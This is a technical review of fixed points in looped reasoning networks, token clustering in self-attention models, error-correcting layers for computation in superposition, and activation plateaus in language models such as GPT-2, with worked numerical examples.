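If a network settles on a wrong answer, contraction pulls it back to that answer after small disturbances. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a stable state that gives a wrong answer a spurious fixed point. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) shows one in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network that solves puzzles. On one problem, the model had two fixed points, one correct and one wrong, and states that started near either moved quickly towards it. When it started closer to the correct point, the model reached the answer in one or two steps. In its normal run, it went to the wrong point first, stayed there for a while, and then jumped to the correct one.

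In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how long four looped models took to settle from many starting states on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic and visual puzzles. On hard problems, fast and slow starts were mixed together at every scale, so a tiny change in the starting state could make a run many times longer. The slow runs lingered near saddles, which are fixed points that attract states from some directions and repel them in others. A state near a saddle can move away without a push, unlike a state at a true attractor. When Lai and colleagues decoded the states near saddles, they found answers that were almost right, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit and maze paths that led to a dead end.

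They also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3, which gives 6,561 candidate answers. Early in training it had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers, and small disturbances shrank in every direction. After about 150,000 training steps the wrong fixed points became saddles, and accuracy rose abruptly. From then on, some small disturbances grew for a while before the state settled, but only in the unknowns that take several steps of algebra to find.

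A change of input can also remove a wrong attractor. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes how this happens while the weights stay fixed. As the vector representing the input changes, the wrong attractor merges with an unstable fixed point and both disappear. For example, at μ = −0.01 the update h_new = h + h² + μ has an attractor at −0.1 and an unstable fixed point at +0.1. The two merge when μ reaches 0, and no fixed point remains above 0, so a state that was stuck near −0.1 moves away.

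### Tokens that attract one another

Mathematicians often study a simplified transformer in which every layer is the same. They leave out the MLPs and treat each token as a particle on a sphere. One layer moves token i from x_i to

x_i,new = normalise(x_i + η V Σ_j A_ij x_j).

Here A_ij is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. The value matrix V transforms what the tokens pass on, η sets the step size, and "normalise" rescales the result to length 1. Suppose there are two tokens at an angle of 90°, V leaves vectors unchanged, η is 1, and each token divides its attention equally between itself and the other. The angle falls to 53° after one layer, 28° after two and 14° after three.

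Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, credits Geshkovski and colleagues with showing in 2023 that tokens in a continuous-time model of this kind tend to cluster into identical vectors. Altafini treats layers as separate steps and finds that the main attractor is consensus, where all tokens become the same vector. That vector points along the eigenvector of V with the most positive eigenvalue, or in the opposite direction. The tokens can also split into two groups at opposite points of the sphere, but this state is rarely stable. In simulations where it was stable, a slightly larger disturbance sent all the tokens to consensus.

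Full consensus would erase almost everything the tokens represent. Later layers would receive the same vector at every position, so they couldn't distinguish one word from another. The weights determine two opposite points the tokens can reach, and the text affects only which one they reach, so the shared vector would carry at most one bit of information about the text.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, found that many separate clusters can be stable instead. In their model V leaves vectors unchanged, and tokens don't attend to themselves. The overlap of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for tokens in the same cluster. A cluster's overlap gap Δ is 1 minus its overlap with the nearest other cluster. For a cluster of n tokens, out of N in total, the attention that goes outside the cluster,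 divided by the attention that stays inside, is at most

((N − n)/(n − 1)) · e^(−β√d Δ),

where d is the number of dimensions and β sets how sharply attention favours similar tokens. Take clusters of two tokens, with β = 1 and Δ = 0.5. If N and d are both 64, the bound is about 1.1, so more than half of the attention could leak out. If both are 1,024, it is about 0.0001. As N and d grow together, the leak vanishes and the clusters stop affecting one another.

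These clusters correct some errors. If one token moves slightly away from its cluster, the other tokens pull it back. But if every token in a cluster turns by the same small angle, the tokens stay aligned and nothing turns them back. The grouping of tokens is therefore discrete, but the direction of each cluster is continuous, and errors in that direction persist as they do along a line attractor. Clusters can also absorb only a limited amount of noise. In simulations with 4,096 tokens, Gao and colleagues added random disturbances of size ε to one large cluster. It recovered when βε² was small and broke into many small clusters when βε² was large.

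The starting state also matters. From random starting positions, tokens moved towards consensus at low β. At higher β, they formed one large cluster and many small ones, and at even higher β, only small ones.

*From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) studies a continuous-time version in which tokens need not come to rest. Earlier work by Geshkovski and colleagues implies that if the attention matrices satisfy certain symmetry conditions, the tokens' movement always increases an energy function and ends at a fixed point. Symmetric weights give a similar guarantee in Hopfield networks. Training a transformer doesn't impose these symmetry conditions on its attention matrices.

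Mireles James dropped them for three tokens on a circle. If V has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, tokens that coincide go round the circle together forever, with a period of 2π/κ. When a is positive, nearby tokens join them. With a = κ = 1, small differences between the tokens shrink to about 0.2% of their original size in one turn. For other matrices, simulations gave strong evidence of chaos, in which small errors grow. In a system of 60 tokens, errors grew in at least 26 independent directions.

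These results differ because the models make different assumptions. Altafini fixes the number of tokens and lets the number of layers go to infinity, so even a tiny leak between clusters has time to act. Gao and colleagues first let the numbers of tokens and dimensions go to infinity, which removes the leak. With finite numbers their clusters also drift and may eventually merge, after a time that scales as

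e^(β√N Δ)/(γN),

where γ, set to 0.3 in their simulations, is the weight of attention in each update. If the constant in front is 1, the same example gives about 3 layers for N = 64 and about 29,000 for N = 1,024. So in a model with 100 layers, clusters could last for the whole computation even if consensus is the only attractor in the long run. Both analyses also choose a V that lets the tokens come to rest: Altafini's main results require its leading eigenvalue to be real and positive, and Gao and colleagues use the identity matrix. Complex leading eigenvalues allow the rotation that Mireles James found.

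### How far the particle models are from trained transformers

Most trained transformers have different weights in each layer, and their MLPs could push tokens apart again. Most language models also let a token attend only to earlier tokens, whereas Altafini's analysis assumes every token can attend to every other.

Altafini's test on ALBERT comes closer to a real model, because all 24 layers share the same trained weights. In 1,000 simulations with 10 tokens each, the tokens quickly became nearly identical, though after 24 layers they had not fully aligned with the predicted direction. Altafini left out the MLPs and simplified the normalisation, so the test describes what ALBERT's attention does by itself, and the complete model could behave differently.

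Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, kept the MLPs and found that contraction depended on the training data. They trained six-layer transformers on artificial sequences of 16 symbols and compared them with similar networks that had no attention. When each symbol depended mainly on the last one or two, the transformer shrank every kind of disturbance faster than the network without attention. When the dependence reached further back, the transformer preserved disturbances in the directions that carried long-range information. The slowest disturbances to shrink then lasted 5.4 times as many layers as the fastest, compared with 1.3 times in the network without attention. This is some evidence of selectivity, since the transformer kept differences that helped it predict the sequence and shrank others faster. But the models were very small, and the disturbances followed known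 patterns in the artificial data.

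## Why computing with overlapping features calls for error-correcting layers

Features in superposition interfere with each other, which creates errors even when nothing outside the network disturbs it. A network that only stores features can tolerate these errors. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that deep networks can also compute with the stored features, layer after layer, if layers that compute alternate with layers that correct errors. Their networks are plain stacks of MLP layers, with no attention or residual stream.

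### Features that a later layer can reuse

The theory treats each feature f as binary, so f(x) is 1 if the input x has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let a(x) be the network's activations on that input. A feature is linearly separable if some readout vector r gives every input with the feature a higher score, r · a(x), than every input without it. The gap between the two groups of scores can be arbitrarily small.

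Hänni and colleagues use a stricter definition. A network represents the features f_1 to f_m ε-linearly if each has a readout vector r_k, which may include a constant offset, such that

|r_k · a(x) − f_k(x)| < ε for every input x.

With ε = 0.1, a readout is always between 0.9 and 1.1 when the feature is on and between −0.1 and 0.1 when it is off. These ranges work like the voltage limits of a logic family. If the next stage's threshold is 0.5, the noise margin is 0.4.

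A later layer can compute with such features. One ReLU that adds two readouts and subtracts 1 gives their logical AND. With ε = 0.1, it outputs between 0.8 and 1.2 if both features are on, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. The output is a usable new feature, but its error can be twice as large as the error in each readout.

Features that are only linearly separable don't allow this. For example, suppose points lie in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1, and each of two features is on when its coordinate is positive. The points (0.001, 0.5) and (−0.001, 0.5) are almost identical but differ in the first feature. A ReLU layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, however large its weights are, so some pairs of points are too close for it to output 1 for one and 0 for the other.

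Hänni and colleagues conclude from the same example that no MLP layer can make the AND even linearly separable. This is too strong, because three ReLUs can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both are. But this minimum can be arbitrarily close to zero, so even very small noise can change the answer.

### Computing many ANDs at once

The simplest way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to use one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead let pairs share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it outputs a positive number only when at least two features in its subset are active. The readout for "A and B" is the average output of the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

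Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes any given feature with probability 5%. Two features A and B then share about 25 neurons. If only A and B are active, all 25 output 1, so the readout is 1. If only A is active, all 25 output 0. Interference appears when A and a third feature C are active but B isn't. About 5% of the 25 neurons also include C, and these output 1 because A and C are both on. The readout for "A and B" is then about 0.05 instead of 0.

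This figure is an average, and some pairs have larger errors by chance. To keep the error below ε for every pair, the construction uses a number of neurons that grows as log⁸m/ε², where m is the number of features. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is very large even when there are few features. If the constant in front is 1 and ε is 0.1, then 1,000 features take about 500 million neurons, a thousand times more than one neuron per pair. Sharing neurons takes fewer of them than using one per pair only above several hundred thousand features.

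Interference also enters earlier if the input features are themselves in superposition. Each neuron then receives small false readings from all features in its subset, including inactive ones. The required width rises to about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer represents every pairwise AND ε-linearly even if its weights are random. So if a researcher can read a combination of two features from a network's activations, that is weak evidence that the network uses it.

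Errors in different ANDs are also related, because every AND that involves feature C depends on the same reading of C. One bad reading can therefore make many answers wrong at once. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how many dimensions a random code needs before a separate threshold unit for each pair can read all the ANDs. Because the errors occur together, making every answer right in nearly all cases takes fewer dimensions than making the average number of wrong answers vanish. For 100,000 features with 10 active and a threshold halfway between the proper values, their formulas give about 1,900 dimensions for the first goal and 2,200 for the second. Majority voting would do little against such errors, because they aren't independent.

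### How the errors grow, and how a layer removes them

A network that computes several steps in a row feeds each layer of ANDs into the next. Each AND adds two readouts, so in the worst case its error is double that of its inputs. An error of 0.05 can grow to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8. The fourth doubling takes it past 0.5, the halfway point between "off" and "on", so the next layer can no longer distinguish the two.

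Now suppose a correcting layer follows each computing layer and divides the error by four. Each computing layer still doubles the error, so each pair of layers halves it. An error of 0.05 rises to 0.1 and falls to 0.025 after the first pair, then rises to 0.05 and falls to 0.0125 after the second.

In their error-correction lemma, Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer exists for networks that store up to about d^1.5 features in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the input features have a sufficiently small error ε, of order 1/√d, one MLP layer can output the same features with an error of ε/c, where c is a large factor that grows slowly with the size of the network.

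The main theorem combines the two kinds of layer. It applies to a logical circuit with L layers of m gates each, on inputs for which at most s of the m values at any layer are 1. A network with 2L layers, each about m^(2/3)·s² neurons wide, can compute the whole circuit for all but a negligible fraction of these inputs. The number of layers can grow as any fixed power of m.

The proof in the appendix shows how to build the correcting layer. Each feature gets a new pattern of +1s and −1s on a small random set of neurons. The layer reads each feature's value from the old activations, multiplies it by the feature's new pattern, and adds the result to those neurons. Reading and writing are both linear, so a single d × d matrix does both, and the layer doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature. The layer then rounds the total on each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

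The rounding function is a staircase, like the transfer curve that von Neumann proposed for systems with many levels. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number and steep in between. The step from 0 to 1, for example, is

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3),

and a few such steps placed side by side make the whole staircase. If a neuron's proper total is 1 and the incoming errors raise it to 1.2, the staircase returns exactly 1. When the errors on every neuron stay below 1/3, the output is exactly what error-free readings would have produced. Within that margin, the layer passes all four tests for error correction. It also uses redundancy, because it spreads each feature over many neurons.

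Some interference remains after rounding because the new patterns overlap. With 10,000 dimensions and four active features, each pattern covers about 50 neurons. An inactive feature shares about one of its 50 neurons with the active features, so its readout is typically off by about 0.02.

No linear readout can avoid this kind of error entirely. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that when features far outnumber dimensions, the largest interference between two features is at least about 1/√d for d dimensions, relative to a true signal of 1. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.01. So the error in the earlier example can keep halving only until it nears this floor.

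The limit of d^1.5 features comes from the rounding step. Each neuron adds up reading errors from every feature whose pattern includes it, active or not. If 20,000 features share the 10,000 dimensions, each neuron receives errors from about 100 of them. If these errors are about 0.02 each and have random signs, they typically add up to 0.2. With a million features, which is d^1.5, they would add up to about 1.4, far beyond the 1/3 that rounding can remove. In general, the total is about

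s^(1/4) · m^(1/2) / d^(3/4),

which stays small only while m is well below d^1.5.

A total of 0.2 is still too large for reliable rounding, because about one neuron in ten would exceed 1/3. If the limit of 1/3 has to be five standard deviations away, this design needs about 200,000 dimensions before it can hold more features than dimensions, while the residual streams of language models have hundreds or thousands. Another design might work at smaller sizes, but the theorem alone doesn't show that this kind of correction is practical in a real model.

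### Whether a network has to correct errors

Hänni and colleagues prove that error correction is enough to let a network compute in superposition, and that simply stacking the AND layers can fail because errors may grow exponentially. They don't prove that correction is necessary, although *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) cites them for that claim. That paper looks for such correction by measuring an exponent for how the response grows with the size of a disturbance.

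A network could work without error correction in several cases. If its errors start at 0.001, they pass 0.5 only at the ninth doubling, and the computation may finish before then. Doubling is also the worst case. Two independent errors of the same size typically combine to 1.4 times that size, so an error of 0.05 would take seven layers to pass 0.5 instead of four. Hänni and colleagues also prove that one sufficiently wide layer can compute any small circuit in a single step. This leaves no intermediate results to correct, but the required width grows exponentially with the depth of the circuit.

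Rounding works because a binary feature has only two proper values. If a feature's strength carried information, such as how positive a review is, rounding would erase it. The features also have to be sparse, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this applies to the intermediate results as well as the input. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

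The correcting layer also replaces the old activations completely, whereas a transformer layer would have to cancel the errors already in the residual stream.

### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a minimum size for networks that compute a particular list of ANDs and return the results in superposition, ready for the next layer. The limit applies to any method because the weights have to record which pairs of features are on the list. There are 499,500 possible pairs of 1,000 features, so specifying 1,000 pairs in order takes about 19 bits each, or roughly 18,900 bits in total. A network consisting of one square weight matrix with 8 bits per weight therefore needs at least 49 neurons.

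In general, computing m′ ANDs takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features. They can store far more, a number that grows exponentially with n. Hänni and colleagues report a smaller neuron count for input features that are not in superposition. This doesn't contradict the limit, because they count an AND as computed once a linear readout for it exists, and they don't count the weights of that readout.

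Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. It makes no errors and can be chained to any depth, but the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of active features. The network assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to them. A neuron gives a positive output only if both inputs are on or if another AND's signals interfere.

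This network also depends on restoration. Its layers spread the interference thinly over many neurons, and then a few steps of offsets and ReLUs turn every value below ½ into 0 and every value near 1 into 1. Adler and Shavit use the same kind of clean-up for a task that involves no logic, in which the network only rearranges its features. Because this method handles nearly n² features, the limit of d^1.5 comes from Hänni and colleagues' design, not from error correction in general.

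### What training finds

These networks are all designed by hand. In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Hänni's co-authors, tested a trained network on a similar problem. The input was a list of 3,072 numbers, all 0 except for two or three 1s, with a little random noise added to every number. The network had to pass this input through a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and return the list without the noise.

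The trained weights fell into separate clusters, one around zero and others around larger values. The positions of the zero weights looked random, like the randomly chosen patterns in Hänni and colleagues' proof. But Vaintrob had helped the network in two ways. The hidden neurons used the function tanh(x)³, which is flat at 0 and levels off at −1 and 1, making it a smooth staircase with three levels. Vaintrob also adjusted the training loss, because when almost every correct answer is 0, a network can get a low squared error by returning all zeros. With a more common activation function and loss, the weights still formed clusters, but less tidy ones.

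Researchers have disagreed about another small model, called compressed computation. Braun and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a network with 50 ReLU neurons that has to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 inputs, most of which are zero. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that individual neurons were helping to compute the function for more than one input.

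Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found a different explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). The model's residual stream leaked a little of each input into the outputs for other inputs, which in effect added an unintended mixing task to the intended one. The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when they removed the mixing.

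Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, July 2026) got the same kind of network to share its neurons by removing the residual connection and changing the loss. With squared error, the network still learned half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes half the inputs exactly and ignores the rest. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. An error of 1 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 under squared error, but a hundred times as much under the fourth power. Every exponent they tried above 2 had a similar effect.

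The trained network gave each input a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that the input switched on. Each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input to its own neurons averaged 0.34, and those to all other neurons averaged −0.02. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's codeword, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. So the input is identified by which neurons are on rather than by their exact values. A rebuilt network that kept the codewords but described everything else with three numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the original's.

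This network's weights contain a discrete code, but its outputs are still continuous because it has to reproduce a continuous quantity. It systematically makes each active output slightly too small, which also reduces the interference on the inactive ones.

Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had the same effect across 400 small networks. In those with 400 features and 200 neurons, training on the fourth power of the error let a linear threshold identify any feature as long as no more than 8 were active. With squared error, the limit was 1. Untrained random weights already allowed 6, however, so training on the fourth power improved only modestly on them.

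Random weights also did well on the AND task. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), networks trained to compute all pairwise ANDs learned dense circuits with binary weights, but a network whose first layer was frozen at random values developed a similar pattern of readouts. The binary weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. Adler and Shavit report stronger evidence for their own design. In later work with Dan Alistarh, they found that small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent also send the inputs of an AND to a shared set of neurons.

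Vaintrob's network is the only one of these trained to remove noise, and it did so in a single pass. The networks trained on compressed computation have one hidden layer, so their errors never reach a second computing layer and training puts little pressure on them to correct those errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether correcting layers would appear in deeper networks. Testing this would require a task with enough chained steps for uncorrected errors to grow past the halfway point.

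## Activation plateaus in language models

If the layers of a language model correct small errors, a small change to an early activation should have little effect on later ones. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They found activation plateaus around the activations that real text produced. Within these regions, changes to an activation barely affect what later layers compute.

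### Disturbing an activation

Most experiments on plateaus follow the same procedure:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the residual stream at the last token after an early layer, often the first.
2. Move this activation a little and put it back in place of the original.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the result differs from that of the undisturbed run.
4. Repeat with larger and larger moves, and plot the change in the result against the size of the move.

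One way to move an activation is to rotate it, which changes its direction but keeps its length. To rotate a vector a by an angle α towards a direction d, let u be a vector of length 1 along the part of d that is perpendicular to a. The new activation is

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u.

For example, rotating (10, 0) by 40° towards (0, 1) gives about (7.7, 6.4). The vector's length is still 10, but its endpoint has moved by 6.8.

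The other way is to interpolate between two activations A and B, recorded from different texts. The moved activation is A + α(B − A), where α runs from 0 to 1. If F is the computation from that layer to a later one, the change in the result is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

and the relative distance is d(α)/d(1). If F were linear, the relative distance would simply equal α, so a quarter of the move would produce a quarter of the change. If A and B each have a plateau, the relative distance stays low at first, jumps somewhere in between, and then stays close to 1.

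### Real activations and random ones

Heimersheim and Mendel compared real activations from ten-token pieces of web text with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance. They rotated both kinds towards other random vectors and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the examples they show, the predictions from a real activation barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, while those from a random vector began to change immediately.

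Their explanation is that a random disturbance changes many features by a small amount each. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a disturbance of length 10 in a random direction typically changes the reading of any one feature by only about 0.36. If later layers set readings that small to zero, as a ReLU with a negative offset does, the disturbance disappears from every inactive feature.

The 40° figure depends partly on how the change was measured. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for activations moved just before the model's output step, with no layers left to correct errors. One reason is that, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If a model gives two tokens equal probability, shifting the gap between their scores by 0.1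 gives a divergence of about 0.001, and shifting it by 1 gives about 0.12, almost a hundred times as much. So the curve starts out flat whether or not the network corrects errors.

But this doesn't explain why real and random activations differ, and Giglemiani and colleagues also found a difference when they measured the distance between final-layer activations. By this measure the plateau slopes gently. When they moved one real activation towards another, the change in the final layer grew linearly over a distance of about 12 on average, then accelerated, and grew fastest at about 21. The two activations were typically about 40 apart, so the fastest growth came roughly halfway between them. The initial linear growth means that later layers don't completely remove small disturbances.

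Heimersheim and Mendel warn that their result may only mean that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A random vector can match the mean and covariance of real activations and still be unlike any activation the model produces. In that case, the result might be due more to the unusual random vectors than to any protection around real activations.

A fairer comparison needs artificial activations that more closely resemble real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues built them from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, which describes a typical activation in GPT-2 small as a sum of about 21 directions. In one version, they replaced each active direction with another that was active about as often, keeping the original strength. In another, they also matched the angles between the strongest direction and the rest. They then moved each activation towards a random activation and measured how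 far it moved before the final-layer activation changed by 20.

Real activations could move furthest. The version with matched angles did about as well as random vectors, and the simpler version did worse. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstructions of real activations still had plateaus, so the SAE's approximation error wasn't the main cause of the difference.

This is a problem for the simplest account of error correction in superposition. If the model restored each feature separately, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau. But the artificial activations may have combined features that never occur together, which Giglemiani and colleagues didn't control for. They also gave each new direction the strength of the one it replaced, so if each feature has its own proper strength when "on", many started at the wrong strength. Either way, using an SAE's directions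 isn't enough to make an activation robust.

### Stable regions grow during training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied how plateaus develop. They interpolated between activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the relative distance rose almost in proportion to α. During training, the curve flattened at both ends and steepened in the middle. The middle was steeper in larger models, and it stopped steepening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one.

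Janiak and colleagues also drew maps of the plane through three activations, colouring each point by how closely its output matched the outputs from those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, the maps showed patches of solid colour with increasingly sharp borders, which they call stable regions. A few maps suggest that some regions split during training. The regions were absent before training, so the transformer's design alone doesn't produce them.

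Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces of the network. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on, so each set of active neurons defines one piece. Janiak and colleagues counted the neurons that changed sign between two activations in the smallest Qwen2 model. Its neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, so the count is only a proxy for the number of pieces crossed. Hundreds or thousands of neurons changed sign in the last layer alone, while the output usually jumped only once. Describing a model by its stable regions could therefore be far simpler than tracking every neuron. But Janiak and colleagues didn't measure how many regions a model has, and there could be too many to list.

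Similar plateaus appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Their absence may depend on the Gemma version or the method, because *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later used rotations to measure plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other recent models.

### Pairs without a plateau

Some pairs of texts give an almost straight curve. Janiak and colleagues found this when they compared the endings "mist" and "dust" for the sentence "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of". They take this to mean that the two similar texts lie in the same stable region. For "The house at the end of the street was", the endings "very" and "in" gave two plateaus with a jump between them.

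The relative distance alone can't confirm this, because dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1, even if the whole move hardly changes the output. A straight line could therefore mean that two activations share a plateau, or that neither has one, as in an untrained model. The size of d(1) would help tell these cases apart.

It is also unclear how much the regions reflect meaning. Among randomly chosen pairs of passages in the smallest Qwen2 model, those with the straightest curves always shared their last token, even when they had little else in common. One such pair ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". The pairs with the steepest jumps had different last tokens. After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so two passages that end in "the" have similar activations. Early stable regions may therefore separate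 words more than meanings. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after the seventh layer of a larger Qwen2 model, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found smooth changes even between two different words. They mixed the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and gave Llama 3 the result in place of a word. When they asked whether this fruit was red, the model's answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the proportion of "bananas" increased. When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered "green" for intermediate mixtures, whereas a two-level gate would have given only the answer for apples or the one for bananas.

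Simple averaging could produce the green answer. If apples gave scores of 3 for red, 2 for green and 0 for yellow, and bananas gave 0, 2 and 3, an equal mixture would score 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so green would win. But unlike in the other experiments, the mixed word came before the end of the prompt and could affect the answer only through attention. "Apples" and "bananas" might also share a stable region, as "mist" and "dust" seem to. Still, Marro and colleagues give clear examples of a model using values between two words instead of pulling them to one or the other.

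### How the MLPs sharpen the boundary

In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the parts of the network that produce plateaus. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. At each later layer they measured

r = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where x is the disturbed state and A and B are now the states that the two original texts produce at that layer. If x is 3 units from A and 9 from B, r is 0.25.

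The plateaus became flatter and the jump steeper with each layer. The number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement mattered most. When Shinkle and Heimersheim kept that number fixed and moved both points deeper into the model, later layers had a weaker effect but plateaus still appeared, so no single layer is responsible for the jump.

They then replaced each attention block's output with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that it couldn't respond to the changing activation. The plateaus remained almost the same. When they did this to the MLPs instead, the plateaus vanished. Attention could in principle produce plateaus too, because it converts scores into shares that add up to 1. Once one token has nearly the whole share, raising its score further changes little, but this effect was small in this model. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language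 Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute plateaus mainly to the MLPs, based partly on their own observations of newer models.

Another possible explanation for the plateaus was LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block uses it. Along the path from A to B, the vector became shorter near the jump, and LayerNorm magnifies changes to a short vector more than changes to a long one. But a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had nearly identical plateaus. Researchers made that version by removing LayerNorm from a trained model and training it further, so other parts of the network could have taken over its role.

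Shinkle and Heimersheim measured each MLP's sensitivity by the size of its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Sensitivity was low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between them, where more neurons also changed sign for the same distance moved. The peak was narrower in deeper layers, partly because earlier layers had already pulled most of the interpolated states away from the boundary.

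### Comparison with a logic gate

The finished curve has two flat ends and a steep middle, like the transfer curve of a logic gate that copies its input. The boundary between plateaus corresponds to the gate's forbidden zone.

A gate can restore a signal in one stage, but in GPT-2 Large the effect builds up over many layers, so each needs to contribute only a little. If every layer reduced a small displacement by 5%, relative to the distance between A and B, about 17% of it would remain after 35 layers. The steep part can build up in the same way. Some pairs in the smallest Qwen2 model had a maximum slope above 10, meaning that 1% of the move caused more than 10% of the change. To produce a slope of 10 over the 23 layers after the disturbance, each layer needs to stretch distances near the boundary by only about 10.5%.

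These are relative distances. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer from layer to layer, so a disturbance can grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to the gap between A and B. The relative size matters more for a noise margin, as in the recurrent networks that Chung and colleagues tested.

A bigger difference is that gates of one logic family all use the same two voltage ranges, whatever signal they carry, while in the plateau experiments the researchers choose A and B, and the curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 by definition. The curve shows that the model treats states near A much like A, but not that activations from thousands of different texts gather around a limited set of states. Plateaus are therefore good evidence of insensitivity and some evidence of contraction, but they don't establish whether the states are discrete.

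### Do plateaus need error correction?

Image classifiers also have flat regions with steep borders. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, measured how much a network magnifies a small patch of its input space. For example, if it doubles distances in one direction and triples them in another, it magnifies areas six times. They found that training increases magnification near decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes.

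Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a 34-layer network to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, then blended a photograph of a horse with one of a frog. Magnification was highest where the prediction changed and low near the original images. This contrast grew with depth, as it did in GPT-2 Large. The network also magnified areas around wrong boundaries, but not between correctly classified images of the same class. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a network trained without labels using the Barlow Twins method, but no clear pattern with another method, SimCLR. They could examine only lines and planes through a space of thousands of dimensions.

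A classifier that separates horses from frogs has to stretch the space between them, and a language model that predicts "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in" has to do something similar. Plateaus could therefore be a by-product of learning to give different outputs for different inputs, with no special mechanism for removing interference. The two explanations are compatible, because a logic gate is also very sensitive near a threshold and much less sensitive elsewhere. But the shape of the curve can't show which of them is the reason training produced plateaus.

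Ordinary robustness could also cause plateaus. Training rewards a network for giving similar answers to similar inputs, which could flatten its response around the kinds of data it has seen. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the sensitivity of image classifiers varies drastically with how close an input is to the training data. A language model that had learned this kind of robustness would also have plateaus that sharpen during training and are weaker around random activations. Most of the results from GPT-2, OLMo and Qwen2 fit this explanation as well as error correction in superposition.

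*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* raises a third possibility, that real activations lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Later layers might push a disturbed activation back onto this surface without treating any feature separately. This would correct movement off the surface but not along it, just as a network that stores the time of day on a circle might return a disturbed point to the circle without correcting the time. It would explain why artificial combinations of SAE directions have weak plateaus, since most of them would lie off the surface. It would also allow smooth changes between similar texts. To distinguish this from the correction of individual features, researchers have to compare disturbances in different directions.

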